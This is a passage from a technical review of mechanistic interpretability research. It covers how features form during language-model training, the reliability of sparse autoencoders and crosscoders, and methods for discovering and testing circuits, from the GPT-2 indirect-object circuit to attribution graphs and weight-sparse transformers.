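For example, take a long text that uses only four words and alternates between adjectives and nouns, such as "red ball blue car blue ball red car". Each word makes up a quarter of the text, and after an adjective the two nouns are equally likely. The weight from "red" to "ball" is then η × ¼ × (½ − ¼), or η/16. The weight from "red" to "blue" is η × ¼ × (0 − ¼), or −η/16. The full set of weights, in units of η, is:

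| Current word | Next: red | Next: blue | Next: ball | Next: car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| blue | −1/16 | −1/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| ball | 1/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |
| car | 1/16 | 1/16 | −1/16 | −1/16 |

The columns for "ball" and "car" are identical because the same words precede both. Multiplying these columns entry by entry and adding the results gives 4 × (1/16)², or 1/64, while the same calculation for "ball" and "red" gives −1/64. "Ball" and "car" never appear next to each other in the text, but the weights already group them as the same kind of word. Im and colleagues call this relationship interchangeability.

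Attention introduces a further statistic: how often one word appears anywhere before another. At the start of training, each head weights all earlier words equally, so the gradient links the average of the context to the next word. In TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, this statistic associates "fish" with "pond", "lake" and "boat". The pair counts associate "red" with "ball" and "truck", and interchangeability groups "they" with "she" and "he".

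Different parts of the model start learning at different times. The gradient for a head's output-value part passes through the output matrix, which is zero during the first step, so this part starts to change only at the second step. The query-key part depends on both the output matrix and the output-value part, so it starts to change at the third. After five steps with a learning rate of 0.01, the factors multiplying the three leading terms are 0.05, 0.001 and 0.00000035. The model therefore learns pair frequencies first partly because it can store them in the matrix closest to the output, not only because they are simple or common.

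To test the theory, the team trained a three-layer model on the 3,000 most frequent words of TinyStories. With a learning rate of 0.005, the formal guarantee covers only about the first five steps, but the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. With a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 passes. By then, the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for random guessing, to 5.35.

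Pythia-1.4B has MLPs and far fewer dimensions than vocabulary tokens, so the researchers could only compare patterns of similarity between tokens. These patterns matched the theory closely early in training, then diverged from it, beginning in the earlier layers. The theory thus describes a real model's starting point, but it can't explain how superposition forms, because its words never have to share dimensions.

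### How the source of the data shapes the geometry

Text also reflects circumstances that no single word reveals. Suppose a person's writing depends on their mood and the weather, each with three possible states. To predict the next word well, a model has to estimate from the text so far how likely each state is. It could track all nine combinations, which takes eight numbers because the probabilities add up to one, or it could track mood and weather separately, which takes two numbers each.

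For N such circumstances, the combined format needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions, while the separate format needs only 2N. The separate format loses no information if the circumstances are independent given the text. Otherwise, it loses information the model needs about how the probabilities for one circumstance depend on another.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which format transformers use. They generated sequences from five independent hidden processes and merged the five outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the data identified the separate processes. The combined format would need 242 dimensions and the separate format 10. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in a small four-layer transformer's activations. After training, 11 dimensions did, and the model represented the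 processes in nearly perpendicular planes. Results were similar in a larger model, whose 480 dimensions left enough room for the combined format.

The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and representing each process separately becomes less accurate. The transformers still learned a representation with about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With enough noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost information.

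In these experiments, the data source determined which planes formed and how the activations were arranged within them. The early preference for separate planes must come from the network or the training method, because it appeared even when it made predictions worse. Shai and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern in recurrent networks, so it isn't unique to transformers. Natural text has far more hidden circumstances, and nobody has a complete list of them, so this kind of check isn't possible for a large language model.

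### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

To find features in a real model, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on its activations. Its encoder computes how active each feature is in an activation vector x, and its decoder rebuilds x from the active features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

The vector eᵢ detects feature i, and dᵢ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. In the version that Templeton and colleagues applied to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, training minimises

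‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder uses only a few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. The second part includes the length of dᵢ because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid the penalty by making fᵢ tiny and dᵢ very long. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, so the features may have left up to 35% of it unexplained.

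Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints number their features differently, and nothing links feature 500 in one to feature 500 in the other. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for both. For an earlier checkpoint A and a later checkpoint B, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ·xᴬ + eᵢᴮ·xᴮ + bᵢ)

x̂ᴬ = f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + … + bᴬ

x̂ᴮ = f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + … + bᴮ

Each feature has a single activation fᵢ but a separate decoder direction dᵢ for each checkpoint. If the feature doesn't help reconstruct the activations at checkpoint A, the sparsity penalty shrinks dᵢᴬ towards zero. The relative decoder norm, ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖), therefore shows when the feature is present. If the directions have lengths 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B, the ratio is 0.9, which suggests the feature formed between the two checkpoints. A value near 0.5 means the feature is about equally strong at both.

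Ge and colleagues checked this interpretation with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect each feature from the activations at a single checkpoint. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder lengths, so features with longer decoder vectors were indeed easier to detect.

However, a feature can be present without affecting the model's answers. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore estimated how much removing each feature would lower the model's preference for the correct answer at each checkpoint. They divided each effect by the sum of that feature's effects over all checkpoints and called this share the relative indirect effect.

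### From tokens to grammar to shared concepts

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each model. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network. These weakened abruptly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training. Some formed suddenly and others gradually. Once formed, most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come earlier.

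In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared first, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence and help to continue it appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model, the more complex features tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

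Bayazit and colleagues followed the features that models use for subject–verb agreement. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from about 50%, the level of guessing, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. This corresponds roughly to steps 64 to 2,000, so it overlaps with the period in which Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. The relative indirect effects show how the model's methods changed:

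| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The model first relied on particular words and word fragments and later on whole grammatical categories. Its accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but new grammatical features kept gaining influence, a change that a behavioural test would not have detected. OLMo-1B, which trained on 3 trillion tokens, showed the same trend over a longer period.

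In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, many early features worked in only one language. After 6 billion tokens, its main-verb detector responded only to English, and the features that worked across languages mostly detected punctuation. By 55 billion tokens, a feature for the concept "boss" responded to "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", and a later one responded to names in six languages. On the agreement task, English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their top features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, when sharing had dipped slightly.

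Hindi and Arabic were exceptions. Hindi shared mainly punctuation features with the other languages, and its most important features contained more information about the verb's object and aspect. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is because a Hindi verb can agree with its object as well as its subject. But the languages that shared the most features also use the same script, and some may be better represented in the training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of grammar.

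None of these experiments changed the training data, so they show an order but not what causes it. The best evidence that frequency matters comes from a study of individual words by Chang and Bergen, cited by Barez and colleagues. It found that frequency is the main predictor of the order in which language models learn words. For children, word length and concreteness also matter.

### Drifting directions and late outputs

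According to Barez and colleagues, a feature's direction continues to drift after its meaning is established and eventually stabilises. Ge and colleagues found that most feature directions became nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions around step 1,000, then rotated more slowly for the rest of training. The large early turn is hard to interpret because the features they measured barely existed before step 1,000, and the direction of a very short decoder vector may be mostly noise.

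The model's output layer also reorganises at about the same time. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted the crosscoder to the rows of the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. In three Pythia models, the matrix changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. They also tested whether simple classifiers could sort Pythia-160M's rows into 35 word categories, such as animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were detectable by step 1,000.

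As a result, a model can contain information before its outputs reflect it. At step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's final hidden states could classify a sentence's subject as singular or plural almost without error, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" no better than chance. Researchers who date a capability by the model's first correct answers may be dating changes in the unembedding matrix.

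He and colleagues also decoded hidden states from early in training with the finished model's unembedding matrix. This raised Pythia-1B's accuracy at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy was only 57% after they rotated the finished matrix to match the early one as closely as possible. The improvement depended on how the two matrices were oriented, so the probe is better evidence that the early hidden states already contained the information.

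To find the cause of the delay, one experiment trained small models on the same data in the same order, varying only the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. Each fourfold increase halved the step at which the typical feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. It also reduced the early gap between what a probe could read and what the model could express in its output. The final losses differed by at most 0.06. The training settings, rather than the data, must therefore have caused the differences in timing.

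These models had only 31 million parameters. About 42% of those were in the unembedding matrix, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models. In OLMo-2-7B, the unembedding matrix changed most at a similar stage, 1% to 3% of the way through the main part of training, but the peak in change wasn't clear enough to rule out chance.

### How far the dictionaries can be trusted

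Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts learn different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of the features for Llama-3-8B matched between runs. It also cites evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues that features from separate runs largely span the same subspaces, even when the individual directions differ. One feature's history is therefore weaker evidence than a pattern across thousands of features. When He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to the Pythia unembedding matrices, 20 showed the greatest change in the same period, and the other showed it in an adjacent period.

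The choice of checkpoints also affects the results. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B, 24% of features peaked early and then decayed. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, that share fell to 0.02%.

Another problem is that autoencoders find interpretable features even in untrained networks, as Ge and colleagues note, citing earlier studies. A random embedding table gives every token its own vector, so an autoencoder can find a direction that responds to a single token even if the network has learned nothing. In Pythia-160M, most features in the first two layers were present from the start, and those layers mainly contain single-token features.

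A clear meaning is therefore not enough to show that training produced a feature. Researchers can avoid this error by using the untrained network as a baseline. He et al. did this for word categories, counting a category as detectable only after accuracy had risen clearly above its value before training.

Drift can also make an old feature look new. Suppose researchers train separate autoencoders on two checkpoints and treat two features as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. If the direction for plural nouns rotates by 60 degrees between the checkpoints, the similarity is 0.5. The researchers would conclude that the model had lost one feature and gained another, even though it represents plural nouns at both checkpoints.

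A crosscoder largely avoids this mistake because it lets a feature have a different direction at each checkpoint and matches features by when they are active. It can still split a feature if the inputs that activate it change slightly during training, and this could also look like one feature replacing another. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw such splits among very active features.

Massive activations can hide an autoencoder's reconstruction errors. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values at a few tokens, so a single direction can contain most of the variance in the activations. Delisle and Tan measured shares between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers of ten models. If this direction contains 97% of the variance, an autoencoder that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a fifth of the remaining variance still explains 99.4% of the total. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders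 explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

The same direction distorts rankings of feature importance. Many different sets of features can add up to it, as long as their components in other directions cancel out, so each training run produces a different set. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, which makes the feature look important. In five models, including three from the Pythia family, 44 to 48 of the 50 features ranked most important had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

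Delisle and Tan found the problem mainly in newer autoencoders that limit how many features are active without penalizing the size of their activations. Adding this penalty for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features that matched between runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards also raised the share, to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

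The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues may have the same weakness. They use an activation function called JumpReLU, which also produced unstable rankings in Delisle and Tan's tests, and their sparsity penalty levels off for large activations. Delisle and Tan didn't test crosscoders, so the size of the effect is unknown. It would affect the variance explained and the choice of important features more than the overall order in which features appear. Even with the dominant direction removed, only 44% to 68% of all features matched between runs, so massive activations can't be the main reason dictionaries differ.

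## Circuits: how they are found and how a claimed circuit is tested

Researchers look for circuits, which consist of components and the connections between them, to explain how a model computes one feature from another or turns features into an answer. Even a complete list of the model's features would not explain this.

A circuit specifies both the components that matter for a behaviour and the connections between them. For example, heads A and B might both help to predict a name in two different networks. In one network, A finds a repeated name and B uses A's output to choose the answer. In the other, A and B contribute independently. Ablating either head lowers performance in both networks, so the two networks have the same list of important heads but different circuits. Unlike such a list, a proposed circuit also implies that the behaviour should survive when researchers ablate everything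 outside the circuit.

### From a behaviour to a circuit

A search for a circuit usually starts with a narrow behaviour that is easy to score. The best-studied example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should predict "Mary", the indirect object. The usual measure, m, is the logit difference, which is the model's pre-softmax score for "Mary" minus its pre-softmax score for "John".

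Researchers then write a second prompt that differs in one fact. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. They could then patch a single connection by running the model on the original prompt and giving one later component an earlier component's output from the altered prompt, changing nothing else. The resulting change in m is that connection's score.

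The next step is pruning. Tigges and colleagues ranked connections by the size of their scores and searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance. To test such a set, researchers patch every connection outside it with activations from the altered prompt and measure its faithfulness, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

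Here m(empty) is the result when the patch covers the whole network. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully patched model has −3.5, because it now gives "John" the higher logit. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 6.3/7, or 90%. A circuit that gives both names equal logits still gets 50%, so a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without the baseline.

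The second prompt largely determines what the search can find. If it replaces "John" with a random name, the circuit has to explain why the model prefers "Mary" to that name, which is a different task. Any computation that both prompts share, such as recognising that a name should come next, cancels out, so it doesn't appear in the circuit.

### The gradient shortcut and its benchmark scores

Exact patching requires a separate run of the model for every connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the scores in a few runs, using the gradient:

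change in m ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a and a′ are the activations on the original and altered prompts. The estimate is good if m is roughly linear between them. Suppose instead that m equals a up to a = 1 and then stays at 1. Patching from a = 3 to a′ = 0 lowers m by 1, but the estimated effect is zero because the slope at a = 3 is zero. Attention can behave this way, because when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a small change in its scores barely changes the weights.

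A common remedy, called integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between a and a′. In this example, five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7) have an average slope of 0.4, which gives an estimate of −1.2, much closer to the true −1.

Averaging doesn't help when connections interact. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the answer, patching one alone has no effect, so even exact patching gives both a score of zero. More generally, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) points out that the effect of one pathway can depend on another pathway into the same component. Many methods also give each connection a single score for the whole prompt. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) criticises this because a head may matter at only one token.

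Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare such methods. One of its scores is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, over circuits of many sizes. Lower is better:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
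| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Gradient at one point | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The shortcut performs almost as well as exact patching, and on Qwen it performed better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because limited compute forced them to use fewer examples for the exact method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which teams improved the results further by combining several methods and regularising the search.

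Each score is an average over all circuit sizes up to the whole network, so circuits with fewer than a tenth of the connections determine only about a tenth of it. A method can therefore score well without finding a small circuit. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that the score also penalises methods for correctly finding components that hurt performance, since including them early lowers the circuit's faithfulness.

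Mueller and colleagues ran a more direct test on a network they had trained to contain a known circuit. They measured how often each method ranked a true connection above a false one, which would happen half the time by chance. The best method did so 81% of the time, and exact patching only 28%. A high faithfulness score on an ordinary model therefore does not guarantee that a method has ranked the connections correctly.

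### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues did most of their search by hand, before these automated methods existed. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which is tiny by current standards. They started at the output and worked backwards, patching the direct paths from each head to the components they had already identified. Their circuit has 26 heads of seven types:

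| Type of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals its position |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attends to the word after the first "John" and sends a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Reads these signals and steers later heads away from "John" |
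| Name-mover | Last word | Attends to "Mary" and raises its score |
| Negative name-mover | Last word | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
| Backup name-mover | Last word | Takes over if the name-movers are missing |

The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. The second "John" receives the position of the first, and the four S-inhibition heads carry that position to the last word, "to". There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads also transmit the identity of the repeated name, but the position has the larger effect.

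Wang and colleagues tested the three name-mover heads separately by feeding them names and checking which words their output favoured. The input name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They then applied three criteria to the whole circuit. Their measure F is the average logit difference. For the full model M it is 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John".

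- **Faithfulness** compares F(C), the performance of the circuit C alone, with F(M). The difference was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- **Completeness** requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. If the circuit has left nothing out, removing the same heads should hurt it as much as it hurts the full model.
- **Minimality** requires that for every head there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head too makes a clear difference. Every head passed, but some changed F by only about 1% of its original value.

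The circuit failed the completeness test. The differences between the circuit and the full model were small when the team removed random sets of heads or all heads of one type from both. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original performance. The full model must have other ways to do the task that the circuit leaves out.

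When the team removed all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone could not have distinguished them. But the simpler circuit failed completeness even on random sets.

The team also left all the MLPs in place when measuring the 87%, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the ability. They ablated heads by replacing their output with an average over sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains only how attention heads choose between two names, given the rest of the model.

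Within these limits, the proposed circuit led to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should make it choose the wrong one more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised how often the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Inserting a sentence about "John" instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

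Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues later described a more specific function, copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a word that has already appeared and that earlier layers strongly predict. Copy suppression hurts GPT-2 small's performance on the task by suppressing "Mary", but it helps the Pythia models because their heads mainly suppress "John", the name that appears more often.

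The model is also less reliable than Wang and colleagues' accuracy figure of 99.3% suggests. That figure counts an answer as correct as long as the model ranks "Mary" above "John". When Mueller and colleagues let GPT-2 small choose from its whole vocabulary, it got 92% right, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured 79.7% on its own set of prompts.

The circuit is now so well known that it no longer works as a test for automated interpretability. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 recites the published head types from memory. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) therefore uses networks with built-in circuits in its new benchmark, which tests explanations of circuits. Earlier benchmarks tested only whether a method could locate the right components.

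### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that do many unrelated jobs, so a circuit made of them can only be a rough description. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from features instead. Its main tool is the transcoder, which has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing that input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and has a separate output direction for that layer's MLP and each later one. A single feature can therefore represent a signal that the original model repeats over several layers.

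Replacing all the MLPs with transcoder features gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the team adds the transcoder's errors back in as separate "error nodes" and holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their original values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the effects between features become linear. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is simply

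A(s → t) = fₛ · w(s → t)

where fₛ is the activation of feature s and w(s → t) adds up all the direct paths between the two features. An attribution graph displays these influences, after pruning, for one prompt.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

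The graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the team replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state, evidence that a graph drawn only from the model's outputs could not have provided.

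The method still leaves much of the computation unexplained:

- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%.
- For a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement model without error nodes predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The team had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.
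- Pruning removes about 90% of a graph's nodes and about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains.
- Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

A replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original model through different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested for this by changing features in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

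Because attention patterns are held fixed, the graphs also can't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B. The graph showed that the answer came from the token "B" but not why the model attended to that option, which is the interesting part. Induction heads pose the same problem, since their function is largely to determine where to attend.

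Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Networks with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a network whose circuits are small to begin with. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

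The team wrote 20 simple tasks and pruned the models to the smallest circuit that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with the same training loss. Performance held up when the team replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value, but dropped severely when they removed only the circuit.

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has nine connections:

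1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the output of the first neuron as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the output of the other neuron, which determines which closing mark the model predicts.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised that the average should shrink as a list gets longer, so the model should fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. Correctly predicting errors on inputs that the researchers had not used to find the circuit is harder than achieving a good faithfulness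 score.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found understandable roles for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers, a far larger fraction than in dense ones.

However, these models are very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse training also changes the mechanism under study. Two networks trained on the same data to the same loss can have circuits of very different sizes, so the data alone don't determine how a network organises a computation. To study existing models, the team trained sparse networks alongside dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations, but the results are preliminary.

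### Decomposing the weights themselves

Transcoders imitate a network's layers with different functions. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead split the network's own weight matrices into simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can operate on features in superposition. Training adjusts the pieces so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible are needed on any one input.

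The crucial test removes the pieces that a given input supposedly doesn't need. Removing them all at once might do no harm only because their effects cancel out, so the method searches for the combination of partial removals that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it. This is a stricter version of the completeness test, in which Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst case.

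Researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into pieces. Many of the attention pieces had a clear function but were spread over several heads, which suggests that circuits made of whole heads sometimes divide the computation in the wrong places. They also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing the relevant pieces by hand.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended weight decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model over a hundred times larger, and used it to recover mechanisms from the indirect-object circuit. They tied each piece to features in the activations because, without this constraint, the same weights can be split in many equally valid ways.

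### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

Circuits in general may have this problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that the field's tests can't single out one explanation. Their argument has four premises:

1. A mechanistic explanation identifies an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out.
2. Two explanations of the same behaviour conflict if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.
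3. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes certain tests, such as reproducing the network's outputs or correctly predicting the effects of interventions.
4. Conflicting explanations of the same network can pass these tests perfectly.

If so, passing the tests doesn't establish that an explanation describes the network's actual mechanism.

The evidence for the fourth premise comes from networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler operations compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

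Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in this network that reproduced XOR perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches under intervention, including some for each algorithm. In slightly larger networks, the number of explanations grew rapidly.

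One reply is that the tests in the third premise are too weak. Wang and colleagues describe a model with two parallel circuits, either of which is enough on its own. Each is perfectly faithful, but only the two together are complete, so some of the 85 circuits may be parts of one larger explanation. This reply is right about circuits that researchers test only in isolation, but it is less convincing for the 159 matches, which had already passed an intervention test. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the simplest explanation could not narrow the candidates to one.

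One could dispute the second premise on pragmatic grounds. Physicists use different formulations of classical mechanics that give identical predictions, and perhaps an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour. That standard may be enough for editing a model, but it is riskier for predicting behaviour in new situations, where two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree.

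The problem may also be specific to toy networks. XOR has only four different inputs, so many explanations can fit the network's behavior. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model performs far more varied tasks, but it also has far more components.

Three 2026 studies of real language models gave mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search found circuits with different components, but the circuits were interchangeable, so the differences didn't indicate different mechanisms. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found competing circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model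 families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

The results also depend on the method of ablation. In the same study, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from another input led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* cites work by Miller and colleagues in which seemingly minor choices of this kind strongly affected faithfulness scores. A faithfulness score is therefore specific to the inputs and ablation used, and a circuit that holds up across several sets of inputs and ablation methods deserves more confidence.

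### Do circuits persist through training?

If the same behaviour can have several circuits, a network might also switch between them as it trains. Tigges and colleagues looked for such switches in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used integrated gradients to find circuits for four simple tasks at many checkpoints across 300 billion tokens of training.

The heads involved did change. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took its place, and performance on the task didn't fall. Another head, which had continued sequences such as "Thursday, Friday", lost this function towards the end of training while a head in the last layer strengthened.

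The algorithm for finding indirect objects hardly changed during training once the circuit had formed. Tigges and colleagues identified it in the fully trained Pythia-160M, then measured how much each step depended on the expected types of attention heads at each later checkpoint after the circuit formed. These heads accounted for more than 70% of the effect for the last step and generally more than 50% for the others. Larger models used much the same algorithm, but they had duplicate-token heads, which Pythia-160M lacked.

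This is good evidence that the main algorithm persisted, but not that it was the only one. The researchers looked for steps they already knew from the end of training, so they could have missed an additional strategy that the models used temporarily. The tasks were also simple enough for small models, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

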